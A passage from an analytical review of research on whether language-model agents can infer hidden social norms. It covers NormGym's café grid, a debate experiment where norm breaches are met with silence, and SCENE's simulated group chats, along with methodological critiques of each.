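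NormGym demands less of a model's vision than transcribing the whole grid would, because the text gives everyone's position and the newcomer only needs to spot an occasional red X. Large models probably detect most of these marks, but they may miss enough to learn less from other people's breaches.

Vision is a poor explanation for the 173 moves. If distance is counted in steps, 83 of the café's 165 squares are within six steps of a single person in the middle, so under the model's rule, people from the other two groups could not have moved anywhere in about half of the room. The model could have noticed that they were moving constantly without measuring anything precisely.

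### Is the difficulty about norms at all?

Models may struggle partly because they are bad at discovering hidden rules of any kind. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared 517 people with five leading models in 43 small grid worlds whose workings they had to discover themselves. People did better in every world, even though none had norms or anyone to enforce them.

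In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on a classic psychology puzzle. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and proposes other triples to find out whether they fit too. A player who sees 2, 4, 6 might guess "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, but it would also be yes if the rule were "increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it fits the second rule but not the first. All eleven models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and those that did so more often tended to solve fewer puzzles. Prompting the models to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

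A NormGym newcomer has an even stronger reason not to test its guess, because it loses 20 points if the test goes wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol did not need to run its own tests, because the other agents ran 173 that it could learn from, but it ignored the results. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes the same failure in language-model agents that act in simulated environments and calls it belief inertia.

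In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), by contrast, models proposed batches of candidates and received data on them, and every model tested revised its beliefs more than the data justified. The difference may be that a requested measurement is hard to overlook, whereas the evidence against the six-square rule was the absence of penalties.

Models can sometimes make good use of what others do. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs and could look at what a peer had last chosen and earned. A simple algorithm earned clearly more when it could watch its peers, while three small language models gained no clear advantage. Yet 93% of the time that a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied an option, that option was better than any it had found alone. The groups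 lost that benefit because their members explored less, and some used so much of their budget deciding whom to watch that they had none left to act.

In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) give the best evidence that models can learn a norm from compliance alone. They wrote 38 group chats whose members follow an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions in one word. The model reads a chat, in which nobody breaks the norm or objects to a breach, and writes the next message. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the norm in 36.8% of the chats without a hint, and in 84.2% when told that a local pattern or norm might be relevant. The same model scored 24.0% in NormGym, where the instructions contain a stronger hint.

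The two scores aren't directly comparable. Real friends might well have the norms in these chats, so a model has probably seen similar ones, and another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro did the grading. The hint also barely helped GPT-5.5. Still, the result rules out a general inability to learn from people who behave correctly. In a chat, the model can see the whole history as text. From these comparisons, my best guess is that a complete written record would raise NormGym scores considerably, but the 173 moves suggest it would not close the gap.

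### Extra rules and harmless habits

An agent that pays little attention to others should at least be hard to distract. Li and colleagues tested this with eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test. They gave all the background agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every step or always using the same exit, that was unrelated to the norm and never drew a penalty. A newcomer that merely copied the other agents would have adopted the habit.

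GPT-5.6 Sol still passed every test on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the two norms that put a door off limits. On one, it took the others' pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

This is decent evidence against simple copying, but it covers only one model and norms the model had already mastered. It also fits the asymmetry, because a newcomer that learns mostly from its own penalties will pass this kind of test and, for the same reason, overlook useful evidence.

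The newcomers' final guesses include many invented rules even without a planted habit. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules for a single norm. GPT-5.6 Sol classified these rules and found that 43% had no basis in the norm or the instructions, while another 29% only repeated the instructions. In one community where the queue bends left, Claude described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Such caution barely affects joint success, because a newcomer can obey any number of imaginary rules and still pass if it finishes its errands in time.

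### A million steps of trial and error

For comparison, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one small neural network per norm. Each was a deep Q-network, which estimates how many points each possible move will eventually bring and picks the move with the highest estimate. Each network trained for a million steps in the café, 5,000 times as many as a language-model newcomer gets.

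The better of two designs reached 12.7% joint success in the café and 2.0% in new layouts. Nearly all of its successes came from access norms, where it reached 44.4%. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, the networks completed at least 98% of the errands in the café. With the penalties, they completed at most 16%, waited on about 55% of steps, and did nothing but wait in roughly one test in five. They had apparently learned that standing still reduced their reward less than breaking a norm twice.

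Extra points for each step towards the goal got the networks moving again, and the better design then completed 55% of its errands. But its joint success fell to 7.3%, so the extra task reward did not help the networks find the norm.

### Training a model to learn norms

The researchers also tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with a separate version for each family. A model tested on "nobody may leave by the right door" had therefore practised on the left and bottom doors but not the right one.

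They used four kinds of exercise. For each question, the model produced four answers, and a program scored them. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average score of the other three answers),

so if one answer out of four is right and scores 1, it gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer gets −1/3.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Joint success in the full game |
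|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% to 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose the best permitted move | 26.0% to 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% to 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose moves and judge others | 39.7% to 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model got much better at every exercise, even with norms it had not practised, but little of this improvement carried over to the full game. The best result, 13.7%, is 7 successes in 51 tests, and those successes could come from as few as three norms.

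Li and colleagues suggest that exercises in choosing moves and in judging others work better together than alone. But before the exercises, the combined version had already learned to imitate successful games by other language models, while the version that only judged others had not. That head start may explain some of the difference.

After training, the model's guesses in the full game still barely changed when it watched other agents, even though it had learned to judge other agents' moves with about 80% accuracy. It may have learned to rely on the history of earlier penalties supplied in the judging exercises. In the game, the memory lists only the newcomer's own penalties.

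## The community debate experiment: silence as the penalty

In NormGym, a red X appears over an agent as soon as it breaks the norm, so the newcomer knows which move was wrong. People rarely give such clear feedback. Someone who words a question badly on an online forum, for example, may get no answer. Wynn and colleagues used this kind of penalty in a simulated community whose members discuss exam questions. If a newcomer's message breaks a hidden norm about how to write, the only reply is "No response."

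### One question, round by round

The newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model. The two background agents run on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that is better at the questions used in the experiment. The agents debate 50 hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, taken from the MMLU-Pro collection. For each question, they answer, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Reading the others' reasoning makes the newcomer more accurate, so the newcomer has something to gain from learning the norm.

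Suppose the norm is to write the invented word "plok" in place of "therefore". All three agents first answer the question. One background agent writes "The mass stays the same, plok the acceleration doubles" and picks C. The newcomer writes "The acceleration stays the same, therefore the answer is A." The program finds a "therefore" and no "plok", so both background agents withhold their reasoning from the newcomer, though they still share it with each other. The newcomer must then write its next message without any new information. If it had used "plok", it would have received both agents' answers and could have corrected its mistake. Each debate has three such rounds.

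In some rounds the newcomer only watches the other two. The chance of this falls from 100% on the first question to zero on the last, so the newcomer sees examples of correct behaviour before it has to take part regularly.

The newcomer's instructions don't mention a norm. They encourage it to reason with the other agents and, if the others avoid discussion, to "find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue". So the newcomer knows it should try to end the silence, but it hasn't been told that its own wording is the cause. It might sensibly apologise or ask what was wrong, but the others would not answer unless the message also happened to obey the norm.

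Silence carries very little information. Even a newcomer that knew the norm was one of 48 possibilities might need six attempts to identify it from the replies alone, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 cases. The real newcomer has no such list and learns only that its message lacked something or contained something it shouldn't have. Watching the background agents is far more informative here, because an unfamiliar word in both agents' messages is hard to miss.

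### Forty-eight rules of style

Wynn and colleagues adapted 38 of their 48 norms from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check. These norms include writing fewer than 30 words, using the word "true" exactly twice, adding a dagger symbol and ending with a farewell. The other ten use made-up words. The paper's example is replacing "because" with "brimble", and the norms on its list include using "plok" for "therefore", using "drendal" for "and", and starting every message with "gramblix".

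As in NormGym, the rules are arbitrary so that a newcomer can't already know them. This works better for "gramblix" than for some of the other rules, because chatbots often open with "Great question!" and write several paragraphs without being required to. In the published results by norm, the rule to write at least three paragraphs has the highest compliance rate, at 65.8%, but some of that compliance is probably accidental.

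### A memory of ten debates

The simplest newcomer has only a memory, a record in its prompt of the messages it sent and the replies it received in its last ten debates. Wynn and colleagues found that it rarely followed the norm and that its accuracy stayed below 30%, well short of its accuracy in a control experiment where the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. A version that used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic, also largely failed to follow norms.

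Wynn and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a separate component for inferring norms, but the comparison doesn't quite support this. The prompts for three of the four components they tried mention that a norm exists, while the memory-only newcomer gets no such hint. A hint like that can matter a great deal, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the group chats of *LoSoNA*. Adding it to the memory-only newcomer's prompt would have shown how much of the improvement came from the hint rather than the component.

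The failure with Claude is also hard to interpret. If Claude was answering the questions itself, it could probably get most of them right without help, so it would have had little reason to work out why two weaker agents had stopped talking to it.

### Four ways to read the same transcript

The idea of a separate component for norms is slightly older than the debate experiment. In *Normative Modules* (2024), an agent asks whether the community would criticise an action and whether a given institution would, and learns how much weight to give the institution's verdict. The components in the debate experiment instead have to work out what the community disapproves of.

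Each component rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it, and can use a larger model than the newcomer's. For example, a component might have transcripts in which the background agents say "plok", and receive a new draft from the newcomer that reads, "The voltage doubles, therefore the answer is B."

Direct Edit calls the model once, giving it the transcripts and asking it to edit the draft to match the "communication patterns" in them. The prompt doesn't mention norms or penalties. The model would probably change "therefore" to "plok" without stating a rule. It might also break the sentence into numbered steps if the background agents tend to write that way.

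In Infer + Edit, the model first summarises the group's rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit the summary. If the summary is that members write "plok" for "therefore", the edit is easy. But the model may describe something else. In one community, members had to include the phrase "As an AI language model". The model's summary mentioned the phrase, but only after requirements for clear, structured reasoning in line with "standard economic or scientific principles".

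The Contrastive component uses the penalty to infer the convention. It first asks the model to identify which of the newcomer's messages met with silence by judging whether the replies dealt with the question. It then asks the model to compare those messages with the background agents' messages and find the smallest rule that explains the difference. Here, the ignored messages contain "therefore" and the others contain "plok". In later debates, it prompts the model to check this rule against new evidence.

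The Theory of Mind component, named after the ability to work out what others think, calls the language model five times after each debate. The model compares the messages and records its best guess at the norm and what remains uncertain, such as whether "so" is allowed. It then estimates what each background agent believes the norm to be and how strongly that agent is teaching or enforcing it, and combines all this into a revised rule.

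Some of the published prompts conflict with the norms. The Contrastive edits prompt requires plain text with "no special characters", although 16 of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. The Theory of Mind prompts include an instruction to ignore differences in length, although two norms are word limits. They also require an inference about what each background agent believes, but provide the agents' messages without identifying who wrote each one. A low score for one of these components may therefore reflect its instructions as much as its approach.

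### How often the newcomer followed the norm

The type of norm made a large difference. These averages cover all four components and the models that ran them.

| What the norm requires | Example | Messages that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| One small insertion | Include a check mark | 60.8% |
| A made-up word, or a fixed opening or ending | Begin with "gramblix" | About 45% |
| A word used at least so many times | "Correct" at least twice | 41.8% |
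| Control over the whole message | Fewer than 30 words | 31.7% |
| A made-up word in place of a real one | "Drendal" for "and" | 30.1% |
| A word used an exact number of times | "True" exactly twice | 17.2% |

These rates depend on both finding the norm and carrying it out. An editor that infers "true exactly twice" still has to count, and one that has learned that "drendal" means "and" still has to catch every "and" in the message. In NormGym, Li and colleagues separated the two skills by also testing a model that already had the norm. Wynn and colleagues report no such test for the debates, so it is unclear how many of the failures on exact counts are failures to learn the norm.

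Scores also depended on the model doing the editing. Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 68.5%, compared with 35.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5-nano. Direct Edit was the best and most consistent component, with 61.4%. Infer + Edit reached 63.3% with Gemma but only 11.9% with GPT-5-nano and 5.9% with Qwen, probably because a poor summary harms every edit based on it.

Social reasoning added little when the researchers tested it separately, using Qwen3 8B and one run for each of six norms. With the ordinary Theory of Mind component, the newcomer followed the norm 20.0% of the time. When the component also estimated what the others thought of the newcomer, rated its own confidence, or did both, the rate was between 20.5% and 21.1%. The standard errors were about 15 percentage points, so these differences are no evidence of an improvement.

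The exact figures should be treated with some caution. The appendix gives the check mark's average as 79.0% in one place and 54.5% in another. With Direct Edit, Qwen started its messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time in the community that required it, but used "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time in a community with the equivalent rule, so chance events within a run may greatly affect the results. The averages also include the early questions and the rounds when the newcomer only watched, so they probably understate how well it followed the norm by the end, which is what NormGym measures.

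### Habits that nobody enforces

Next, Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents personal habits in addition to the shared norm, such as writing in lower case or using a lot of exclamation marks. Nobody falls silent if the newcomer doesn't copy these habits. An agent that understood the community would learn the norm and ignore the habits.

The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, and the combinations of model and component that followed the norm better also copied the habits more. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, the two components that take enforcement into account, reduced the copying somewhat but did not eliminate it. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits were a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The Theory of Mind component wrote a rule that required all four. In another community, where the norm was to include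 a star and "velmish" was only a habit, Contrastive required "velmish" and left out the star.

These written rules are good evidence that the mistake often comes from misunderstanding, not just sloppy editing. The evidence is much weaker for Direct Edit, because its prompt asks for consistency with the patterns in the transcripts. The habits are among those patterns, so a model that copies them is following the prompt.

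Many newcomers also copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Because copying any one of the habits counts as over-imitation, this could happen if newcomers copied indiscriminately, with no preference for the wrong features. For example, a newcomer that independently copied each feature of the others' messages 40% of the time would follow the norm in 40% of its messages but show at least one of three habits in 78% (1 − 0.6³).

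### When copying everything makes sense

Copying everything can be a good strategy. In a 2005 experiment, an adult showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box, including some pointless steps. Both groups copied the pointless steps when the box was opaque. When the box was transparent and they could see that those steps did nothing, the chimpanzees skipped them but the children kept copying them.

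In *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019) apply the term only when the learner can see that an action is unnecessary. When the mechanism is hidden, they regard copying any deliberate action as rational. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) found high rates of copying among both children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. It describes one explanation as "copy-all, refine later", in which people copy the whole sequence, then drop the useless parts as they gain experience.

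A newcomer to the debates loses almost nothing by adding a star and the word "side", whereas leaving out the feature that matters is met with silence. Copying both would be a reasonable way to start, but the newcomer never goes on to refine what it copies.

One reason is that copying everything works. A message that contains the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" gets a full reply, which seems to confirm that all four are necessary. The newcomer could discover its mistake by leaving out the star and seeing whether the others still answered.

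*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) poses the same problem in a version of the 2, 4, 6 puzzle. The hidden rule is a category such as "animals", and a player who guesses "vertebrates" has to try an animal outside that guess, such as an insect, to find the mistake. Of the twelve models tested, those that tried examples outside their own guess did much better. GPT-5.2-Chat found 75% of the categories, while GPT-5-nano, one of the models that edited the newcomer's drafts in the debates, found 12%.

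In the debates, though, even a model inclined to try such a test would have had no good opportunity. Under three of the components, the editor must make each draft fit the current rule, and under Direct Edit it must make the draft match the transcripts, so the newcomer leaves out the star only by accident. A model using the Theory of Mind component would also have trouble learning from the accident, because it must check that every newcomer message violates the rule, including those that got a reply. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be wrong. The copying therefore persists partly because of how they built the components.

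But the newcomer could have learned which features were unnecessary without risking anything. If one background agent uses a star, the other does not, and the two keep answering each other, the community cannot require stars. The components' written rules still included such habits, which is the best evidence for Wynn and colleagues' view that the components were imitating without working out what the group enforces. Similarly, in the NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol ignored 173 unpunished moves that contradicted its rule.

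Agents in the two experiments made nearly opposite mistakes, however. NormGym newcomers learned too little from the others' ordinary behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook a planted habit for the norm, while the editors in the debates picked up almost anything the others did. A likely reason is that the debate components receive the others' behaviour as text, with instructions to find or match its patterns. How much a model copies may depend more on what it is prompted to look at than on a general tendency to imitate.

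### Sonnets and a 200-word limit

If the newcomer copies the habits only because they take up little space in a message, it should stop when they take up a lot. Wynn and colleagues tested this by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the background agents long-winded habits. These included beginning with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet, and laying out at least twelve numbered steps of reasoning. Both the newcomer and its component knew about the limit.

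A 14-line sonnet at eight words a line takes 112 words, which leaves 88 of the 200-word limit for the answer. Twenty-six alliterative sentences of five words each would take another 130, so a newcomer that copied both habits would run out of space before it addressed the question.

Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and component. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editing model, both fell by more than half whichever component it used. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the newcomers kept copying and used up their words.

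This is the natural explanation, but they infer the copying from the fall in performance and don't report how often it happened. Long poems and lists could also have made the norm harder to find, because a single lightning bolt is easier to miss after a sonnet. The word limit itself may have left too little room to reason. But the published instructions for the newcomer already ask for fewer than 200 words, so if the ordinary runs used the same instructions, the limit can't be the only cause of the fall.

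Wynn and colleagues also point out that performance fell most for the combinations that had copied most before. But those combinations had also followed the norm most often, so their performance had the most room to fall. Counting the sonnets in the newcomers' messages would be a more direct test, as would a run with the same long habits and no limit.

Even so, the version in which copying lowered accuracy partly answers the objection that copying is harmless. A newcomer that understood the norm could have added the lightning bolt, skipped the poem and kept most of its accuracy. But not every habit was clearly useless. Twelve steps of reasoning might well help a weak model answer a hard question, and the newcomer had no way to know that the experimenters considered them noise.

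### Are children more selective?

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with preschoolers who, in a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, copied pointless actions selectively and considered the material loss from copying. They read the difference as a sign that children understand why they are copying and models don't.

Other experiments that Hoehl and colleagues review support part of this. In one, children watched one adult open a box with unnecessary steps and another open it without them. One adult then left, and the children tended to use the method of the adult who stayed. They evidently kept track of who did what, which the debate components failed to do with stars and lightning bolts. In another, children who first learned the efficient method mostly ignored the unnecessary steps that a second adult showed them later.

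But children do not always give up a habit that puts them at a disadvantage. In one study, they repeatedly lost a race against an orangutan puppet because they kept using the slow method they had seen. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children may have taken the method for a rule that everyone, including the puppet, ought to follow, in which case they too mistook a habit for a norm.

Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) warn in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* that studies of children differ too much in their tasks, instructions and scoring to support broad conclusions. A typical study counts a child as copying whether they tap a box once or five times. The debate program would count using "true" three times instead of twice as a failure. The contrast between selective children and unselective models therefore comes partly from differences in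 scoring, and no one appears to have given both the same task.

*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) asked whether large models would copy as children do, leaving out mistakes and inefficient steps but keeping what the other person meant to do. The debates are a useful but indirect first test of this question, because the agent that answers the questions doesn't do most of the learning. Gemma-3 4B writes the answer, and a separate, often larger model that takes no part in the debate edits it to fit the group. A child at a puzzle box wants the treat and decides which of the steps it sees to copy, whereas the editor is given a draft and some transcripts and told to make the draft fit them.

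The strongest editor, Gemma 4 31B, was also far from the best model available, and it earned the fewest points of the eight models in the *OpenSocialJax* orchard. Testing whether current models can tell a norm from a habit would require putting a strong model into the community as the newcomer, giving it questions it can't answer alone, and letting it decide when to leave out the star.

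## SCENE: hidden norms in group chats

In the debates, the background agents could object only by refusing to answer. Members of a real group chat can also mock a message, add a disapproving emoji or tell the sender to stop. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) places a language-model agent in a simulated group chat whose members object in these ways when it breaks an unannounced norm.

The norms are ones real groups might have, such as answering questions in one line. Models learn many such norms in training, so an agent may comply simply by default. Jacniacki and Bilski therefore arranged the norms in opposing pairs, so that a default that helps in one group causes trouble in another.

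### How a scenario is built

Five choices define a scenario.

| Part | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 13 | Exam results have just come out in a course chat |
| Norm | 14 | Members answer bad news with dark jokes, not sympathy |
| Elicitor, which gives the agent a reason to act | 7 | A classmate asks the agent a direct question |
| Type of sanction | 6 | Others mockingly imitate the offending message |
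| Precedent | 2 | Absent |

When the agent breaks a norm, the others may mock it, ignore it, add corrective emojis, make an oblique remark, point out the breach directly or change the subject. If the chat includes a precedent, another member breaks the norm and the others sanction that member before the agent first acts.

These options allow 13 × 14 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 15,288 combinations. The paper reports 21,952 after removing those that make no sense, so at least one of its counts must be wrong. The error matters little for the results, which come from a sample of 200 combinations.

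Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes each scenario in two stages. In the first, it writes what the agent will see, including a description of the channel and a short biography of each member. It isn't given the norm at this stage, because it might then call the channel "irreverent" or make one member the class clown, and the agent could guess the norm before anyone had spoken. In the second stage, it is given the norm and writes hidden instructions for the other members, but it cannot change anything the agent sees.

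Withholding the norm from the first stage may have a drawback. According to the appendix, this stage also generates four to six opening messages, although the main text says that each chat starts empty. If agents do see these messages, they could see the norm contradicted, for example by a classmate offering sympathy in a group that is supposed to joke.

### Bad news in the course chat

Suppose the agent plays Noor, a student in a chat with three classmates. Its instructions are to respond naturally and keep its messages "short and consistent with the channel". The quoted phrase is a mild hint to fit in, but the instructions don't mention a norm or a test.

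Noor's classmates Ana, Ben and Cleo are language-model agents whose instructions contain the norm but forbid them to state it. Ana says she got 31% on an exam, and Ben offers to send flowers to her degree's funeral. Ben admits that he failed too and asks Noor what to tell his parents. Noor replies that it is so sorry and that one exam doesn't define him. Cleo repeats Noor's sentence in alternating capitals.

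Noor might now suggest telling Ben's parents that the university has run out of passing grades. That change of register would be a sign that it has understood the norm. It might instead keep consoling Ben, or apologize in a way that breaks the norm again: "Sorry, I didn't mean to sound preachy! I'm here if you need to talk."

After every message or reaction from another member, the agent can send a message, add a reaction or stay silent. An episode lasts at most eight turns, but the agent can speak several times per turn because several members may act in one turn.

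### Repair after a sanction

Gemini 3 Flash also judges the finished transcript. It knows the norm and lists four kinds of event: demonstrations of the norm by the other members, breaches by the agent, sanctions, and repairs. A repair is any move in which the agent apologises, retracts, changes register or otherwise backs down. For each episode with at least one sanction,

repair rate = sanctions followed by a repair within three turns / all sanctions.

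If the others sanction Noor in turns 2 and 6, and it backs down only in turn 3, its repair rate is one half.

Jacniacki and Bilski ran each of the 200 combinations five times with each of six models, a total of 6,000 episodes. The experiment cost about $966, less than the cost of two runs of the simulated café in which Ren and colleagues studied smoking and tipping. The last column of the table shows a correlation that measures whether seeing the norm in action helped the agent later.

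| Model | Repair rate | Correlation between earlier demonstrations and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Claude's advantage over Mistral in repairing a breach after someone objects is far too large to be due to chance, but Claude was hardly better at avoiding breaches. The other chat members sanctioned Claude in 547 of its 1,000 episodes and Mistral in 573. The judge found a sanction in more than 99% of the episodes with a breach, so both models must have broken the norm at least once in a little over half of their episodes.

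### Backing down without understanding

Noor's apology would count as a repair even though Noor is still consoling Ben. The published prompt allows only one label per turn, so the judge could not record that the message was also a breach.

Models often apologise without changing anything else. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) analysed 32,340 replies that 14 models gave when simulated users challenged their answers. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. An apology was therefore only a weak sign that the model had reconsidered. The models were often right to keep their claims, since about 96% of their first answers to the factual questions were correct. But in SCENE, an agent that apologises and then keeps breaking the norm has not learned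 it.

Agents repaired more often after direct callouts (80.4%) than after mocking imitations (61.4%). Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models recognise irony as disapproval less often. That is plausible, but a callout also names the offending behaviour and may tell the agent what to do instead. It may also simply produce more apologies. Alnasser and colleagues found explicit apologies in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones.

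People face the same difficulty with indirect objections. In *It's easier than causing confrontation*, Rashidi, Kapadia and colleagues (2020) found that the sanctions people impose on one another on social media don't always help offenders understand what they did wrong.

One published transcript shows how generously the judge can interpret a repair. Claude Opus 4.7 plays Julian, an engineer in a work chat where members answer simple factual questions in one line. Julian writes 15 words about why the existing tests would miss a bug. Marisol replies that she will run another set of tests, which the judge counts as ignoring Julian, the assigned sanction. Julian then reports the cause of the bug in about 26 words. The judge counts this as a concise repair, although it is longer than the breach and nothing in it suggests that Julian noticed an objection.

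SCENE also lacks a baseline for how often an agent would appear to repair a breach if nobody objected. If any compliant message counts as a change of register, an agent that follows the norm in a random half of its messages would appear to repair a breach within its next three messages 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), which is higher than Claude's score. The judge is probably stricter than this in most episodes, but a control group whose members do not object to breaches would show how much of the repair rate is a response to the sanctions.

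Winiarek and colleagues' follow-up, *LoSoNA*, includes groups whose members never apologise when someone points out an obvious mistake. In those groups, an apology, which SCENE always counts as a repair, would itself breach a norm.

### Do demonstrations help?

The correlation addresses learning more directly. For each episode in which the agent breaks the norm, let X be the number of demonstrations before its first breach, and let

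Y = later breaches by the agent / all later actions by the agent.

If Noor saw two dark jokes before consoling Ben, then broke the norm in one of its next five actions, X would be 2 and Y would be 0.2. Jacniacki and Bilski calculate Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely the ranking of episodes by X matches their ranking by Y. ρ runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means agents that had seen more demonstrations tended to break the norm less often afterwards.

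The correlation is clearly negative for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and indistinguishable from zero for the other four models. The published confidence intervals may be too narrow, because groups of five episodes share the same event, norm and other settings. But even if each group counted as only one episode, making the intervals √5 (about 2.2) times as wide, those for Claude and Gemini would still exclude zero. The relationship is modest, however. For Claude, the ranking by demonstrations accounts for about 11% (0.334²) of the variation in the ranking by later breaches.

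A negative correlation can also arise without any learning, because some norms are harder to follow than others. Suppose an agent that never learns breaks a hard norm in half of its messages and an easy one in a tenth. On average, it sends one acceptable message before first breaking the hard norm and nine before first breaking the easy one. It therefore has time to see many more demonstrations of the easy norm before breaking it, and it also breaks that norm less often afterwards. The short episodes would reduce this difference but not reverse it.

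This is a serious problem because compliance varied greatly between norms. It is somewhat reassuring that the four weaker models faced the same norms and showed near-zero correlations. The effect could still be larger for Claude and Gemini if their difficulties were concentrated in fewer norms. Calculating the correlation separately for each norm would help settle this.

The measure also excludes agents that learn the norm without ever breaking it, which is the best possible outcome. An agent that sees two dark jokes, concludes that sympathy is unwelcome and jokes from the start is not counted. The correlation also can't isolate learning by observation, because nearly every agent that broke the norm also received a sanction, and its later behaviour may reflect both the sanction and the demonstrations. The demonstrations may have helped mainly by making the sanction easier to interpret, much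 as the café newcomer learned most by combining what the regulars did with a rebuke.

The precedents could have provided a cleaner test, because the experimenters decided which scenarios had one. Comparing breaches in scenarios with and without a precedent would show whether seeing someone else punished helps, and the result wouldn't depend on when the agent made its first mistake. Jacniacki and Bilski don't report this comparison. It would also require checking that the precedents took place, since the scenario with Julian is supposed to include one but none appears in the published transcript.

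### What the opposing pairs expose

An agent can look socially skilled when its usual style happens to suit the group. In another published episode, the norm is that jokes need a marker, such as a clown emoji, so that nobody takes them seriously. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays an engineer dealing with customers who have been charged twice. It never breaks the norm because it makes no jokes, so the episode doesn't show whether it noticed how the others mark theirs.

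SCENE has seven pairs of incompatible norms. For example, one group responds to bad news with jokes, while its counterpart offers support. Some groups want advice only when they ask for it, while others expect it by default.

Averaged across the six models, the largest published differences were:

| Easier norm | Compliance | Opposite norm | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal address | 0.993 | Formal address | 0.643 |
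| Written replies | 0.971 | Brief reactions | 0.826 |
| Detailed answers | 0.913 | Concise answers | 0.817 |

Jacniacki and Bilski tested models in both informal and formal groups. Every model broke the formal norm more often than the informal one, by between 27 and 44 percentage points. This gap suggests that much of the 0.993 score in the informal groups, which alone would have looked like near-perfect norm learning, came from habit.

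The score of 0.643 is not clear evidence of adaptation either. Many messages in a chat don't address anyone by name or title, so they break neither norm. If 64% of messages were neutral in this way and all the others used first names, agents that never adapted would comply 100% of the time in informal groups and 64% in formal ones, almost exactly as observed. Neutral messages could also explain why the two rates add up to 1.636. The rates of an agent that ignored its group would add up to 1 only if every message had to be either formal or informal.

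The scenarios may also encourage the casual style. The published transcripts identify every member by first name, and an agent can hardly write "Dr Okafor" to someone it knows only as "Priya" until another member uses a title. To measure learning, the researchers would need to count only the messages in which the agent had to choose between first name and title, and check whether its choice changed after it saw how other members addressed each other.

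In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek and colleagues instead showed a Gemini model the final message of each chat without the demonstrations, and discarded the scenario if the model's reply already followed the norm. Without a hint, the eight models they tested scored between 21% and 47% on the remaining scenarios. The hint that had helped Gemini 3.1 Pro so much raised the best score, Claude Fable 5's, from 47.4% to 81.6%. SCENE gives no such hint, so its agents may sometimes have failed because they did not treat the conversation as evidence about how to reply.

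### One model in almost every role

Gemini 3 Flash writes the scenarios, plays the other members, decides who acts next, judges the transcripts and checks whether each episode went as planned. What it treats as a dark joke or a polite rebuke therefore determines what the agent sees and how the agent scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have an advantage in such a community because it comes from the same model family.

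Other studies support this concern. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge pairs of answers. Each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The bias persists even with precise criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used yes-or-no criteria that a program can check, and found that some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an answer that should have failed if they had written it. Judges showed similar favouritism towards other models in their own family.

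Neither study tested Gemini 3 Flash, and a preference between two answers isn't directly comparable with a repair rate. A bias of this size could affect how Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks against the models nearest to it in the table. The bias could not easily explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 22-point lead over Mistral, and it cannot explain why Claude came first.

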